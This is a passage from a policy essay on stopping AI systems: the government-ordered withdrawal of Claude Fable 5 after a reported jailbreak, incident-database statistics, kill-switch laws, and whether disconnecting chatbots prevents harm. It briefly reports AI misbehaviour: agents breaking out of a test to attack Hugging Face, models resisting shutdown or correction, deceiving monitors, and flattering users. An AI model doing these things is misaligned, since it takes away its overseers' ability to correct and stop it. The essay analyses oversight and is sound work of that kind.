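The people who can halt an AI system are often not the ones who notice that something is wrong with it, and neither group may have the legal right to decide. Perez argues that any arrangement for stopping a machine has to settle four questions. The answers get less clear as the machine gets more complicated:

| Question | Escalator | Refinery | AI agent |
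|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The steps, at once | The plant, in a fixed order | Parts of the system, in several places |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Trained operators, regulators and courts | The developer, the company using the agent and the data-centre operator, each for its own part |
| What evidence justifies a stop? | A danger that anyone can see | A measurement beyond a limit set in advance | Mostly the developer's own judgment |
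| Whose knowledge counts? | Everyone's | That of certified experts and officials | Unclear, since each party knows only part of the story |

A pressure reading above the limit is evidence for shutting down a refinery, but the rules also have to specify whether managers must listen to a cleaner who reports a strange smell. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee, including a cleaner, recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The decision therefore stays with someone who knows how to stop the unit safely.

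### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models before anyone had settled any of the four questions. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was for selected security teams and had fewer safeguards.

- On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released both.
- On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials, according to the media reports that Nolan (2026) collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model. Amazon researchers had got it to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked.
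- On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at the company said that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.
- On Friday 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations.
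- On Tuesday 30 June, it lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

The government's directive covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could switch off a model but could not sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access too. Customers could still use its other models. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would let a company apply a similar order more narrowly, but people might then have to prove their nationality, for example with a passport, to use a chatbot.

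A still narrower stop would have blocked only the behaviour that worried the government. Anthropic later built one, a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to an older model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The classifier did not exist on 12 June. Anthropic might have sent all requests about software flaws to the older model in the meantime, but this would have annoyed many programmers, and officials would have had to accept it as a stopgap.

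Who had the right to order the stop is still disputed. The Commerce Department used export-control law, but the government did not publish the directive or explain its legal basis, according to Just Security. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) judges the authority plausible. A Harvard Law Review essay doubts that the export rules fit, because a foreigner who types a question to a model on an American server does not receive the model itself. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute allowed the directive, according to War on the Rocks. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security which stated that it did not create a mandatory licensing system for new models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the directive as exactly such a system, with less process than the voluntary system.

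The evidence concerned a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested the examples in Amazon's report. Weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had produced.

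If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal prevented very little harm, because withdrawing a model prevents only harm that would not have happened without it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that criminals will use a model for an attack costing $1 billion. The expected loss is $20 million. But if they could carry out the same attack with another model nine times out of ten, withdrawing this one averts only $2 million of that loss. Disrupting a service that Anthropic said reached hundreds of millions of people could easily cost more.

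But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Its tests covered the flaws in Amazon's report and could not rule out that someone would extend the technique to more dangerous tasks. The government may also have had other reasons, since Nolan's sources mentioned concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. The directive gave no details, so nobody outside could check.

It was equally unclear whose knowledge should count. Amazon's researchers had found the bypass, and Anthropic knew the model best. American and British government testers had also examined Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a policy institute. Officials had no procedure for weighing these views, and War on the Rocks identifies the lack of a trusted process for testing the claim as the real failure. Personal relations seem to have partly taken the place of such a procedure. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)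 blamed the shutdown partly on clashing personalities and reported officials' complaints that Anthropic had not taken the matter seriously.

Stopping took less than five hours after the letter arrived, while restarting took almost three weeks. An emergency stop should be faster than a restart, but customers could not plan for the restart because no conditions or date had been announced. Anthropic and officials worked out the conditions during the shutdown. Anthropic built the classifier, and researchers from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would use it.

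### Who stops harmful AI in practice

The case is unusual because someone stopped the system. To find out how often this happens, Perez examined about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident using summaries and news reports. Perez resolved their disagreements by rules he had set in advance and, in the hardest cases, by his own judgment. He dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

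In 972 of these, about 80%, nobody and nothing interrupted the harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as an interruption. For example, a security robot that ran into a small child in a California shopping mall resumed its patrol, and the mall took its robots out of service only within the following days.

Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of the 241 incidents that ended in a stop, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began to produce racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and infrastructure providers cut off 34 systems. Technical stops built into the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

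For each incident without a stop, the study also asked whether one had been possible. It never found a stop to be impossible in principle. In 340 cases, someone had a usable means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, something was missing, either the legal authority to use an existing means or the technical means itself:

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
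|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as fabricated videos | 236 | 50 |
| Societal, such as biased risk scores | 129 | 14 |
| Economic, such as fraud | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

American courts kept using COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, for years after journalists and defendants had challenged its accuracy and fairness. It continued to inform bail and sentencing decisions because no institution had the job of suspending it. Authority alone would not stop a car from driving into a lorry that its cameras cannot distinguish from the bright sky, because no official would have the means to act in time. Of the 51 physical cases in the table, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly through self-harm or medical advice. A stop button is of little use for these systems unless a person or program recognises the danger during the conversation.

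The 80% figure is not the failure rate of all attempts to stop AI, because the database collects things that went wrong and will often omit a system that someone switched off before it did any damage. The database also favours visible harms such as deepfakes. The two language models gave matching answers in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been possible. When Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed the result in five.

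The finding about missing authority is weaker than the one about missing stops. Perez told the models to classify harms from AI-generated content on online platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that platforms mainly lacked a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, because platforms can't reliably detect such content before publication, the share of legal gaps would fall from 80% to about 41%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the finding depends on one rule. The contrast for physical harm hardly depends on the rule and matters more for agents. Among the 35 gaps involving systems that act largely on their own, the technical means was missing in 30.

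Officials and companies stopped these autonomous systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for tools that do not act by themselves. This could be because institutions are warier of autonomous systems, or because those systems cause more alarming harm. Few recorded incidents involved resistance by the system itself. Perez found two cases, neither much like the scheming AI described in theoretical work: a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over, and the chatbot Grok, which kept bringing up a political theme after its operators first tried to correct it.

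### What existing laws provide

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to make stopping possible, and only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to systems in operation.

| Law or bill | Who acts | What triggers the stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person assigned to oversee a high-risk system | That person's judgment |
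| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The provider, which supplies the system | Reason to think that it breaches the Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer, which uses the system | Reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed |
| South Korea's informatisation act, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency, by request | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | The developer, the provider or the state authority | A serious incident |
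| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Conditions that the developer sets out in advance |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The US Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed kind of incident |

A hospital in the EU might use a high-risk AI system to decide how urgently patients need care. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to build in "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a safe state. A nurse whom the hospital has assigned to oversee the system can then press it. If the hospital has reason to think that the system is risky, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities under Article 26(5). If the provider thinks that the system breaches the Act, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system under Article 20.

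The public authority in this example has no right to press the button. It can order the provider to fix or withdraw a dangerous product, but may give it up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can also require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it refuses. These powers apply to products on the market, and they suit a system that makes slow, systematic errors better than an agent that is emptying a bank account. The Act also relies heavily on what the provider chooses to disclose. The hospital must judge the risk partly from the provider's instructions and cannot inspect the model. If a software firm puts its own name on the system, it takes over the provider's duties, although the original company may be the only one able to switch off the model.

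South Korea's law looks stronger because an agency head can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But any central agency can make the request, and the law does not specify which one should watch for emergencies or whom it should contact. The technology minister can only recommend that companies adopt a shutdown mechanism. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. Vietnam divides responsibility more clearly. Companies must act on a serious incident, and the state can order a suspension if necessary.

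In China, an AI provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections. These rules serve mainly to control information. They would let an official suspend a chatbot, but they include no procedure for halting an agent already working on other companies' computers.

The United States has no AI law that empowers an official to halt a running system. SB 1047 would have required developers in California to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative under their control, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The state's later law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but gives the office that receives the reports no power to act on the model. On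 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order among several recent proposals, along with a Senate bill and a House bill from Representative Kean. Britain had no binding AI statute in July 2026.

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain conditions for delaying the development or release of a model, but Perez found none for halting one already in use. The companies might still do so, and Anthropic switched off two models in an evening, but without written conditions outsiders cannot know in advance what would make them act.

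### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company that offers them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

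The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order any of these measures once a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its makers did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million
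- the system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from those monitoring it
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

Three of the four conditions do not require damage, so the Secretary could sometimes act before any occurred. But all four require that something has already happened. An official who learned that an agent was about to attack a power station could not order a stop under the bill unless the agent's preparations already met one of the conditions.

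The Fable 5 case probably would not have fitted any of the four. None clearly describes a user who tricks a model into helping him, and nobody had reported deaths or large losses. Even if Congress had passed the bill a year earlier, the government would still have needed another power to act in June. The bill would not have changed export controls.

The bill is also hard to apply to the incident its sponsors cite. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quotes Lieu as saying that unauthorised hacks by advanced models made the bill urgent. The best known of these is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which began during a test. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "structured testing". An official deciding within hours should not have to settle whether the test ended, in effect, when the agents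 broke out of it. The published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind. Adding a sentence to cover tests that affect outside systems would fix the problem.

A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That would ruin a firm that only just passes the revenue threshold. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from the system makes more than that each day, so it might still lose less money by paying the fine than by shutting the system down completely. The government could also go to court, and few companies would want to be seen defying such an order.

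An order to a developer under the Act would not stop copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. The Secretary also could not use the Act to direct a cloud company that merely rents out the computers, although in some emergencies only that company would be able to help. Congress has not passed the bill, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI.

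### Should governments have this power?

A company that earns money from a system has a reason to keep it running, and the system may harm people who are not the company's customers. This is the usual argument for letting a public authority intervene, and aviation shows that intervention can work. In 2019, after two fatal crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence rather than leave the decision to each airline.

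Voluntary cooperation may also be too weak where several companies each control part of a system. Security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker worm, which spread worldwide from November 2008. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have left. Disconnecting an agent that runs on one company's model, another's servers and a third's software would require similar cooperation, perhaps within minutes.

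Some of the strongest critics of the June directive accept that the government should have some power to stop AI deployments. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. Zvi Mowshowitz, who does not think the alleged jailbreak was a jailbreak, argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the White House must be able to have such a model taken offline for good reason and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency.

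Critics worry first about error, because officials have an incentive to order too many stops. An official who fails to prevent a disaster will be blamed for it, while a needless stop harms scattered users who may not complain loudly. A needless stop can also reduce safety. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight called the shutdown reckless because it did not improve safety. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month, objected that such a process keeps the best tools from those who defend computer systems.

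A government could also use this power against a company it dislikes. When the Commerce Department sent its directive, the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company. No public evidence proves that the dispute influenced the directive, and Amazon's warning is another possible explanation. But the government gave so few reasons for the directive that it could not easily dispel the suspicion.

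Censorship is a more serious risk for conversational assistants than for most machines, because their output is largely speech. A government might suspend an assistant for its answers about an election and cite security as the reason. Legion LegalTech touched on this problem in its lawsuit when it invoked an American rule that keeps "informational materials" outside the president's emergency economic powers. The AI Kill Switch Act guards against this fairly well, since its covered incidents don't include a model's opinions. However, it would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or merely the company's terms of service. The Secretary could order this only after a covered incident, but a later law with a lower threshold could use the same capability.

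These objections are good reasons to limit the power but weaker reasons to leave it undefined, because the government has already shown that it can shut a model down without a law made for the purpose. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, Rozenshtein argues that Washington has enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent rules for using it. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, wants Congress to supply those rules. A statute would not stop a determined administration from using export controls again unless Congress also restricted that use, but it would at least give courts a standard for judging an order.

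### Limits on a power to stop

Older safety laws limit this kind of power in different ways. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue an order itself if going to court is impracticable, but the order lasts no more than 60 days. Waiting for a court protects the company better, but a temporary order is better suited to an AI agent that can do damage within hours.

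Perez proposes a temporary power of this second kind. He would let an agency order cloud companies, model-hosting services and others who control the infrastructure to interrupt an agent's activity when this is necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. The AI Kill Switch Act contains only some of the safeguards that he attaches:

| Safeguard | In the AI Kill Switch Act? |
|---|---|
| The order targets specified activity and limits disruption to others | Partly: the measure must be proportionate to the incident |
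| The order states its reasons | Partly: the Secretary must report them to Congress |
| The order expires unless officials show again that it is necessary | No |
| The order says what must happen before a restart, and who decides | No |
| Those affected can obtain a prompt review | Partly: the company can, but the order stays in force meanwhile |

Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and it could also ask a federal appeals court to review it. The Secretary would have five days to answer, but the request would fail if no answer came, so an official could reject an objection by ignoring it. Customers would receive notice of the order but would have no right under the bill to challenge it. The bill does require the model weights and operating records to be preserved, a useful protection that many proposals lack. A mistaken stop could then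 be reversed, and investigators could find out what went wrong.

Safeguards for evidence are the hardest to design because the developer usually has most of it. Anthropic has begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Officials could use the scale to explain why one jailbreak justifies a shutdown and another only a repair. Because the companies are writing it, they may set the threshold for a shutdown too high, so a government testing body should have a say in it.

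Perez would also give outside evaluators an enforceable right to inspect models and contest a developer's findings. In Europe, he would require organisations that use AI to report serious incidents to the authorities and the provider at the same time, instead of telling the provider first. The hospital in the earlier example may well see a pattern of missed emergencies before the provider does. If the hospital presents credible evidence, the authority should have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

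The amount of evidence required could rise with the length of the stop. Officials might need only a credible report to suspend a model for three days, but test results from an independent body to keep it off for longer. Under this rule, the government could still have suspended Fable 5 as quickly as it did after Amazon's warning. By Monday evening, it would have had to show that the model could do something dangerous that others could not, or let Anthropic switch it back on. Three days may be too short to test a more complicated claim. A government could also try to avoid the limit by issuing a new order each time one expired, so any renewal should require new evidence.

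## Whether easy disconnection makes conversational assistants safer

The ability to disconnect an AI system is worth having only if disconnection prevents harm. Disconnecting a chatbot stops it from giving bad advice, but people remember the advice it has already given, and they can ask another chatbot for more.

### Turing and Wiener on turning machines off

The idea of controlling intelligent machines by cutting their power is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk of May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing considered machines that might think more intelligently than people. He suggested that people might keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he did not argue that this would work, and said that humanity would feel "greatly humbled" even if it did. In another talk from about the same time, he expected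 that machines would at some stage take control, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, asked whether people would switch a machine off in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. If it works faster than they can understand it, their criticism may come long after it matters, just as a driver with perfect brakes still hits a wall he sees too late.

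Wiener described human control as feedback, in which people watch what a machine does and correct it, so they need information as well as an off switch. He compared the lack of information to ataxia, in which a patient can fall even though his muscles are sound, because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. In another example, a bottle factory runs at maximum output until its unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner. He could have shut the factory down, but he learned too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to intervene, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want.

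He worried mainly about machines that are faster than people, but he added that similar problems arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. An assistant replies within seconds, but it may take a year to change someone's view of vaccines or their marriage, and the person would not notice the change on any single day.

### The argument in six premises

For conversational assistants, the claim that easy disconnection makes them safer rests on six premises:

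1. The harm ends when the assistant stops.
2. Someone notices the harm in time.
3. That person can stop the assistant and has the right to do so.
4. They accept the cost of stopping it.
5. The assistant does not hinder them.
6. No equally harmful substitute takes its place.

None of these has to hold perfectly. Noticing the harm, having the power to act, accepting the cost and meeting no resistance determine whether anyone stops the assistant in time. What a stop then achieves depends on how much of the harm is still to come and how much of it a substitute would cause. A rough formula for the share of the harm that disconnection averts is

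share averted = *P* × *F* × (1 − *S*)

where *P* is the probability that someone stops the assistant in time, *F* is the share of the harm that a stop can still prevent, and *S* is the harm from substitutes as a share of that preventable harm. With invented values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, disconnection averts 18% of the expected harm. That is well worth having if it is cheap, but it is far from the complete protection that the word "switch" suggests.

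Oliver Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug: speed, imperceptibility, redundancy, dependence, self-defence and copying. These cover most of the ways the second to fifth premises can fail. But Sourbut doesn't ask what unplugging achieves, so none of the six concerns harm that continues after a successful stop, which is a large gap for a system whose main product is words.

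### What remains after the assistant stops

Disconnecting an assistant, unlike stopping a factory press, does not end the harm it can cause, because its words stay in people's notes, beliefs and plans. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells people that they can give up their blood-pressure pills once their readings are normal, and 200 people a day follow the advice (all figures are invented). If the developer withdraws the model after ten days, 2,000 people will already have stopped taking their pills, and the withdrawal will not make them start again. Any strokes that result will mostly happen months later.

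Some experimental evidence suggests that an assistant's effects can outlast its use, though this evidence concerns skills, not beliefs. Taking the mathematics chatbot away from the Turkish students revealed the harm to their skills but did not undo it.

A defender of disconnection can reply that closing a contaminated well is still worthwhile, even though it doesn't cure the people who already drank from it. If the advice about pills would otherwise have continued for 100 days, withdrawing the model on day 10 protects 18,000 of the 20,000 people who would have followed it, while withdrawing it on day 80 protects only 4,000. The argument therefore requires only that much of the harm is still to come when someone acts, which is a weaker premise than it first appears to need.

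Disconnection protects future users, but people who have already received bad advice need further help. The developer of a hosted assistant can contact them, which the publisher of a faulty medical handbook usually can't do with its readers. It could search its stored private conversations for the claim about pills and send each affected user a correction. This works much better for facts than for attitudes. If an assistant has spent three months agreeing with a woman that her sister manipulates her, there is no single false statement for the developer to correct. She may also have little reason to trust a message from the company whose product misled her.

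### Noticing harm in private conversations

Users see only their own conversations with an assistant, and normally nobody else sees those conversations. Sourbut distinguishes between failing to see that a system has become powerful and failing to see that its effects are harmful. The second failure is more likely with popular assistants, because everybody knows they have enormous numbers of users, but an assistant that pushes all of them slightly in the same direction can look normal in every chat.

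Suppose an assistant moves a net 1 in 200 of its users from one election candidate to the other. Among 40 million voters who use it, that is 200,000 people, enough to decide a close election. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, six times the size of the effect. Researchers comparing users with non-users would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They would also have to show that the two groups did not already differ before anyone used the assistant.

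The assistant is much easier to examine than its audience. A tester can ask it the same political question 10,000 times in the words of different invented voters and count which side the answers favour. A bias too small to see in one reply will often show up in the total, and nobody has to read a private conversation. This seems to be the best answer to the objection, but it works only if testers know what to measure. Not knowing what to measure was OpenAI's problem with flattery in April 2025. Sourbut also points out that observing a system's behaviour can't provide general guarantees unless people understand how it works inside.

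Software that looks for rare emergencies in live conversations will often raise false alarms. Suppose an assistant holds 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000 involves someone in immediate danger. A detector that catches 95% of these emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations would raise about 950 correct alarms and 100,000 false ones. If the service ended every conversation it flagged, then for each person in danger it would cut off about a hundred others, such as novelists, nurses and grieving relatives. Even with a false-alarm rate a hundred times lower, around half of the alarms would be false. Ending the conversation is therefore usually a poor automatic response to an alarm. The service could instead show the number of a crisis line or ask a trained person to read the exchange.

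### Acting on the alarm

The person who notices the harm is often a parent, friend or victim with no access to the controls, but someone who has access can act for them. At an emergency hearing in April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's ChatGPT account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend had sued the week before, alleging that he had used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. The order disconnected only him, so it caused far less disruption than withdrawing a model would.

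For many assistants, users' dependence is a greater obstacle to disconnection. Sourbut expected early pressure against unplugging AI to come perhaps as much from emotional as from economic dependence, and the protests over GPT-4o have so far proved him right. He also expected people to resist out of concern for AI welfare, a concern he considers misplaced for now, though he concedes that nobody knows. He therefore sees large risks in letting people regard AI systems as pets, friends or partners. Someone who finds real comfort in such a companion might reasonably answer that the risk is worth taking.

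Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that companies' incentives work against using a kill switch even where building one is trivial. Legal liability gives a company a reason to shut a system down sooner if it expects to pay for the harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight American state attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026. But lawsuits take years, and a company can respond by improving its warnings instead of its readiness to shut the system down.

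An assistant that only writes replies cannot reach the controls that switch it off, so it could hinder disconnection only by influencing people. Sourbut lists propaganda and influence over key operators among the ways a system might defend itself. The companion apps that respond to a goodbye by appealing to the user's guilt or curiosity show a mild version of this, whether or not anyone designed them to. It mostly affects users who are trying to leave, because a developer can withdraw a model without talking to it first. The experiments on shutdown resistance suggest that an assistant with tools could do more, so its developer has to keep the shutdown controls out of its reach.

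### Moving to another assistant

Users who lose one assistant can open another within a minute. If the fault comes from a common practice, such as training models on users' approval, the new assistant may well share it. If 80% of users moved to a competitor's model that was half as harmful, that model would cause 40% of the harm that the disconnection was supposed to prevent.

Disconnection can increase total harm. If 60% of users move to an assistant that is twice as harmful, *S* is 1.2, and total harm is 20% higher than if the original assistant had stayed on. This might happen if a mainstream assistant shut out distressed teenagers and many of them switched to a companion app with no safeguards.

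The court order about the alleged stalker has the same weakness. It bound OpenAI but not its competitors, so the man could have tried another company's assistant. However, that assistant would have lacked his earlier conversations, unless he copied them over, and might have questioned what he said about the woman. Some people also never replace a service they have lost. Small obstacles like these reduce *S*, though they do not make a substitute impossible.

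Many faults also occur in only one version of one model. A developer that replaces a faulty version chooses where its users go and can test the replacement for the same fault first. If it shuts the assistant down completely, its users find different services on their own. For most faults in a conversational assistant, replacing it is therefore probably safer than removing it. Removal makes more sense if the developer has no safe version to offer, or if the user is dangerous and would misuse any version.

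### Five cases

The premises hold to very different degrees in practice. In the table, "partly" means that a premise is either half true or true only in some versions of the case.

| Case | Harm ends | Someone notices | They can and may act | They accept the cost | No hindrance | No equal substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flattering update | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A user in crisis | Partly | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
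| Slow influence on millions | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| An assistant with tools | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| A companion on downloaded weights | Partly | No | Only the user | No | Partly | No |

OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 is the most favourable case for easy disconnection. Users noticed the fault within days because the praise was absurd, and OpenAI could easily replace the model. Even so, replacing it did not undo the decisions people had made while using it, and the restored version was also too flattering. A slightly milder version that gave sensible-sounding reasons for leaving a job or a husband might have stayed in use for months.

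**A user in crisis** is a much harder case, and the best-known example is still in court. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and encouraged him. They say he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day by March. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that no safeguard ended a conversation, told his parents or referred him to a person. They argue that OpenAI had the means to stop the conversations, since ChatGPT broke off when users asked for copyrighted song lyrics.

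OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected to OpenAI's argument that Adam had violated its terms of use (Insurance Journal, 2025).

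The lawsuit is now part of a group of cases that California courts are handling together (court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). According to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), the joint proceedings were still at an early stage in August 2026, when a judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers.

If the allegations are true, the main failure was that nothing happened after the software registered the danger. In Wiener's terms, the family describes paralysis rather than ataxia. But detection is incomplete when no person reads the flag. His parents could have taken away his phone at any time, but they say they did not know there was a reason to.

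The two sides also seem to differ on what a safe response is. The family wants the court to make ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when self-harm or methods of suicide come up. In its defence, OpenAI points to ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help, which a chatbot can give only while the conversation continues. Ending the conversation could leave a frightened person alone or send them to a less careful chatbot, but continuing it gives the model more chances to fail. The family cites OpenAI figures that suggest the risk of continuing is serious. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% over several exchanges.

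An assistant could avoid the worst harms of both by refusing to discuss methods, staying available for everything else and bringing in a person. After the family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit a teenager's use and receive an alert if ChatGPT determines that he may be in distress. These controls let someone who knows the child decide whether to disconnect him. They don't help an adult who lives alone, or a teenager whose parents are causing his distress.

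Disconnection achieves least against an assistant's slow influence on the opinions of millions. By the time anyone has measured the effect, people hold the opinions as their own and have passed them on. The developer can stop the assistant, but an official who ordered the developer to stop it because of its political bias would risk engaging in censorship. Other assistants may have the same bias if they learned from similar text.

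Easy disconnection may still matter here as an option people always have, rather than as an emergency measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses a much more extreme outcome, in which people gradually and permanently lose meaningful influence over the future without any sudden disaster. It stresses that handing decisions to AI does not by itself lead there, as long as people can still replace the systems and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. Similarly, voters who can easily drop an assistant for a newspaper, a teacher or another assistant are less exposed to its errors, even if no one ever shuts it down.

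An assistant with tools can do more damage per minute, so disconnecting it quickly prevents more harm. Such assistants are becoming more common, since OpenAI began adding autonomous agents called Dots to ChatGPT in October 2026. Disconnection does not undo what an agent has already done, and some of its actions are permanent. But those actions leave records in files and accounts, so people can find them more easily than a change in someone's opinion. Users are also less likely to seek a substitute that causes the same harm, because an owner whose agent wrongly deletes customer records does not want another that does the same. The exception is a criminal using an agent to break into computers, who will look for a replacement immediately.

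**A companion on downloaded weights** is physically the easiest of the five to disconnect, but it can be among the hardest to make safer that way. Its user can turn off the computer or delete the file without a company's permission or access to a data centre. But nobody else can do this for him, and nobody else sees the conversations. If the companion encourages him to give up his friends, he is the person least likely to notice the harm or want to act. Even if he deletes it, he can download it again the next evening.

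### Three views of the switch

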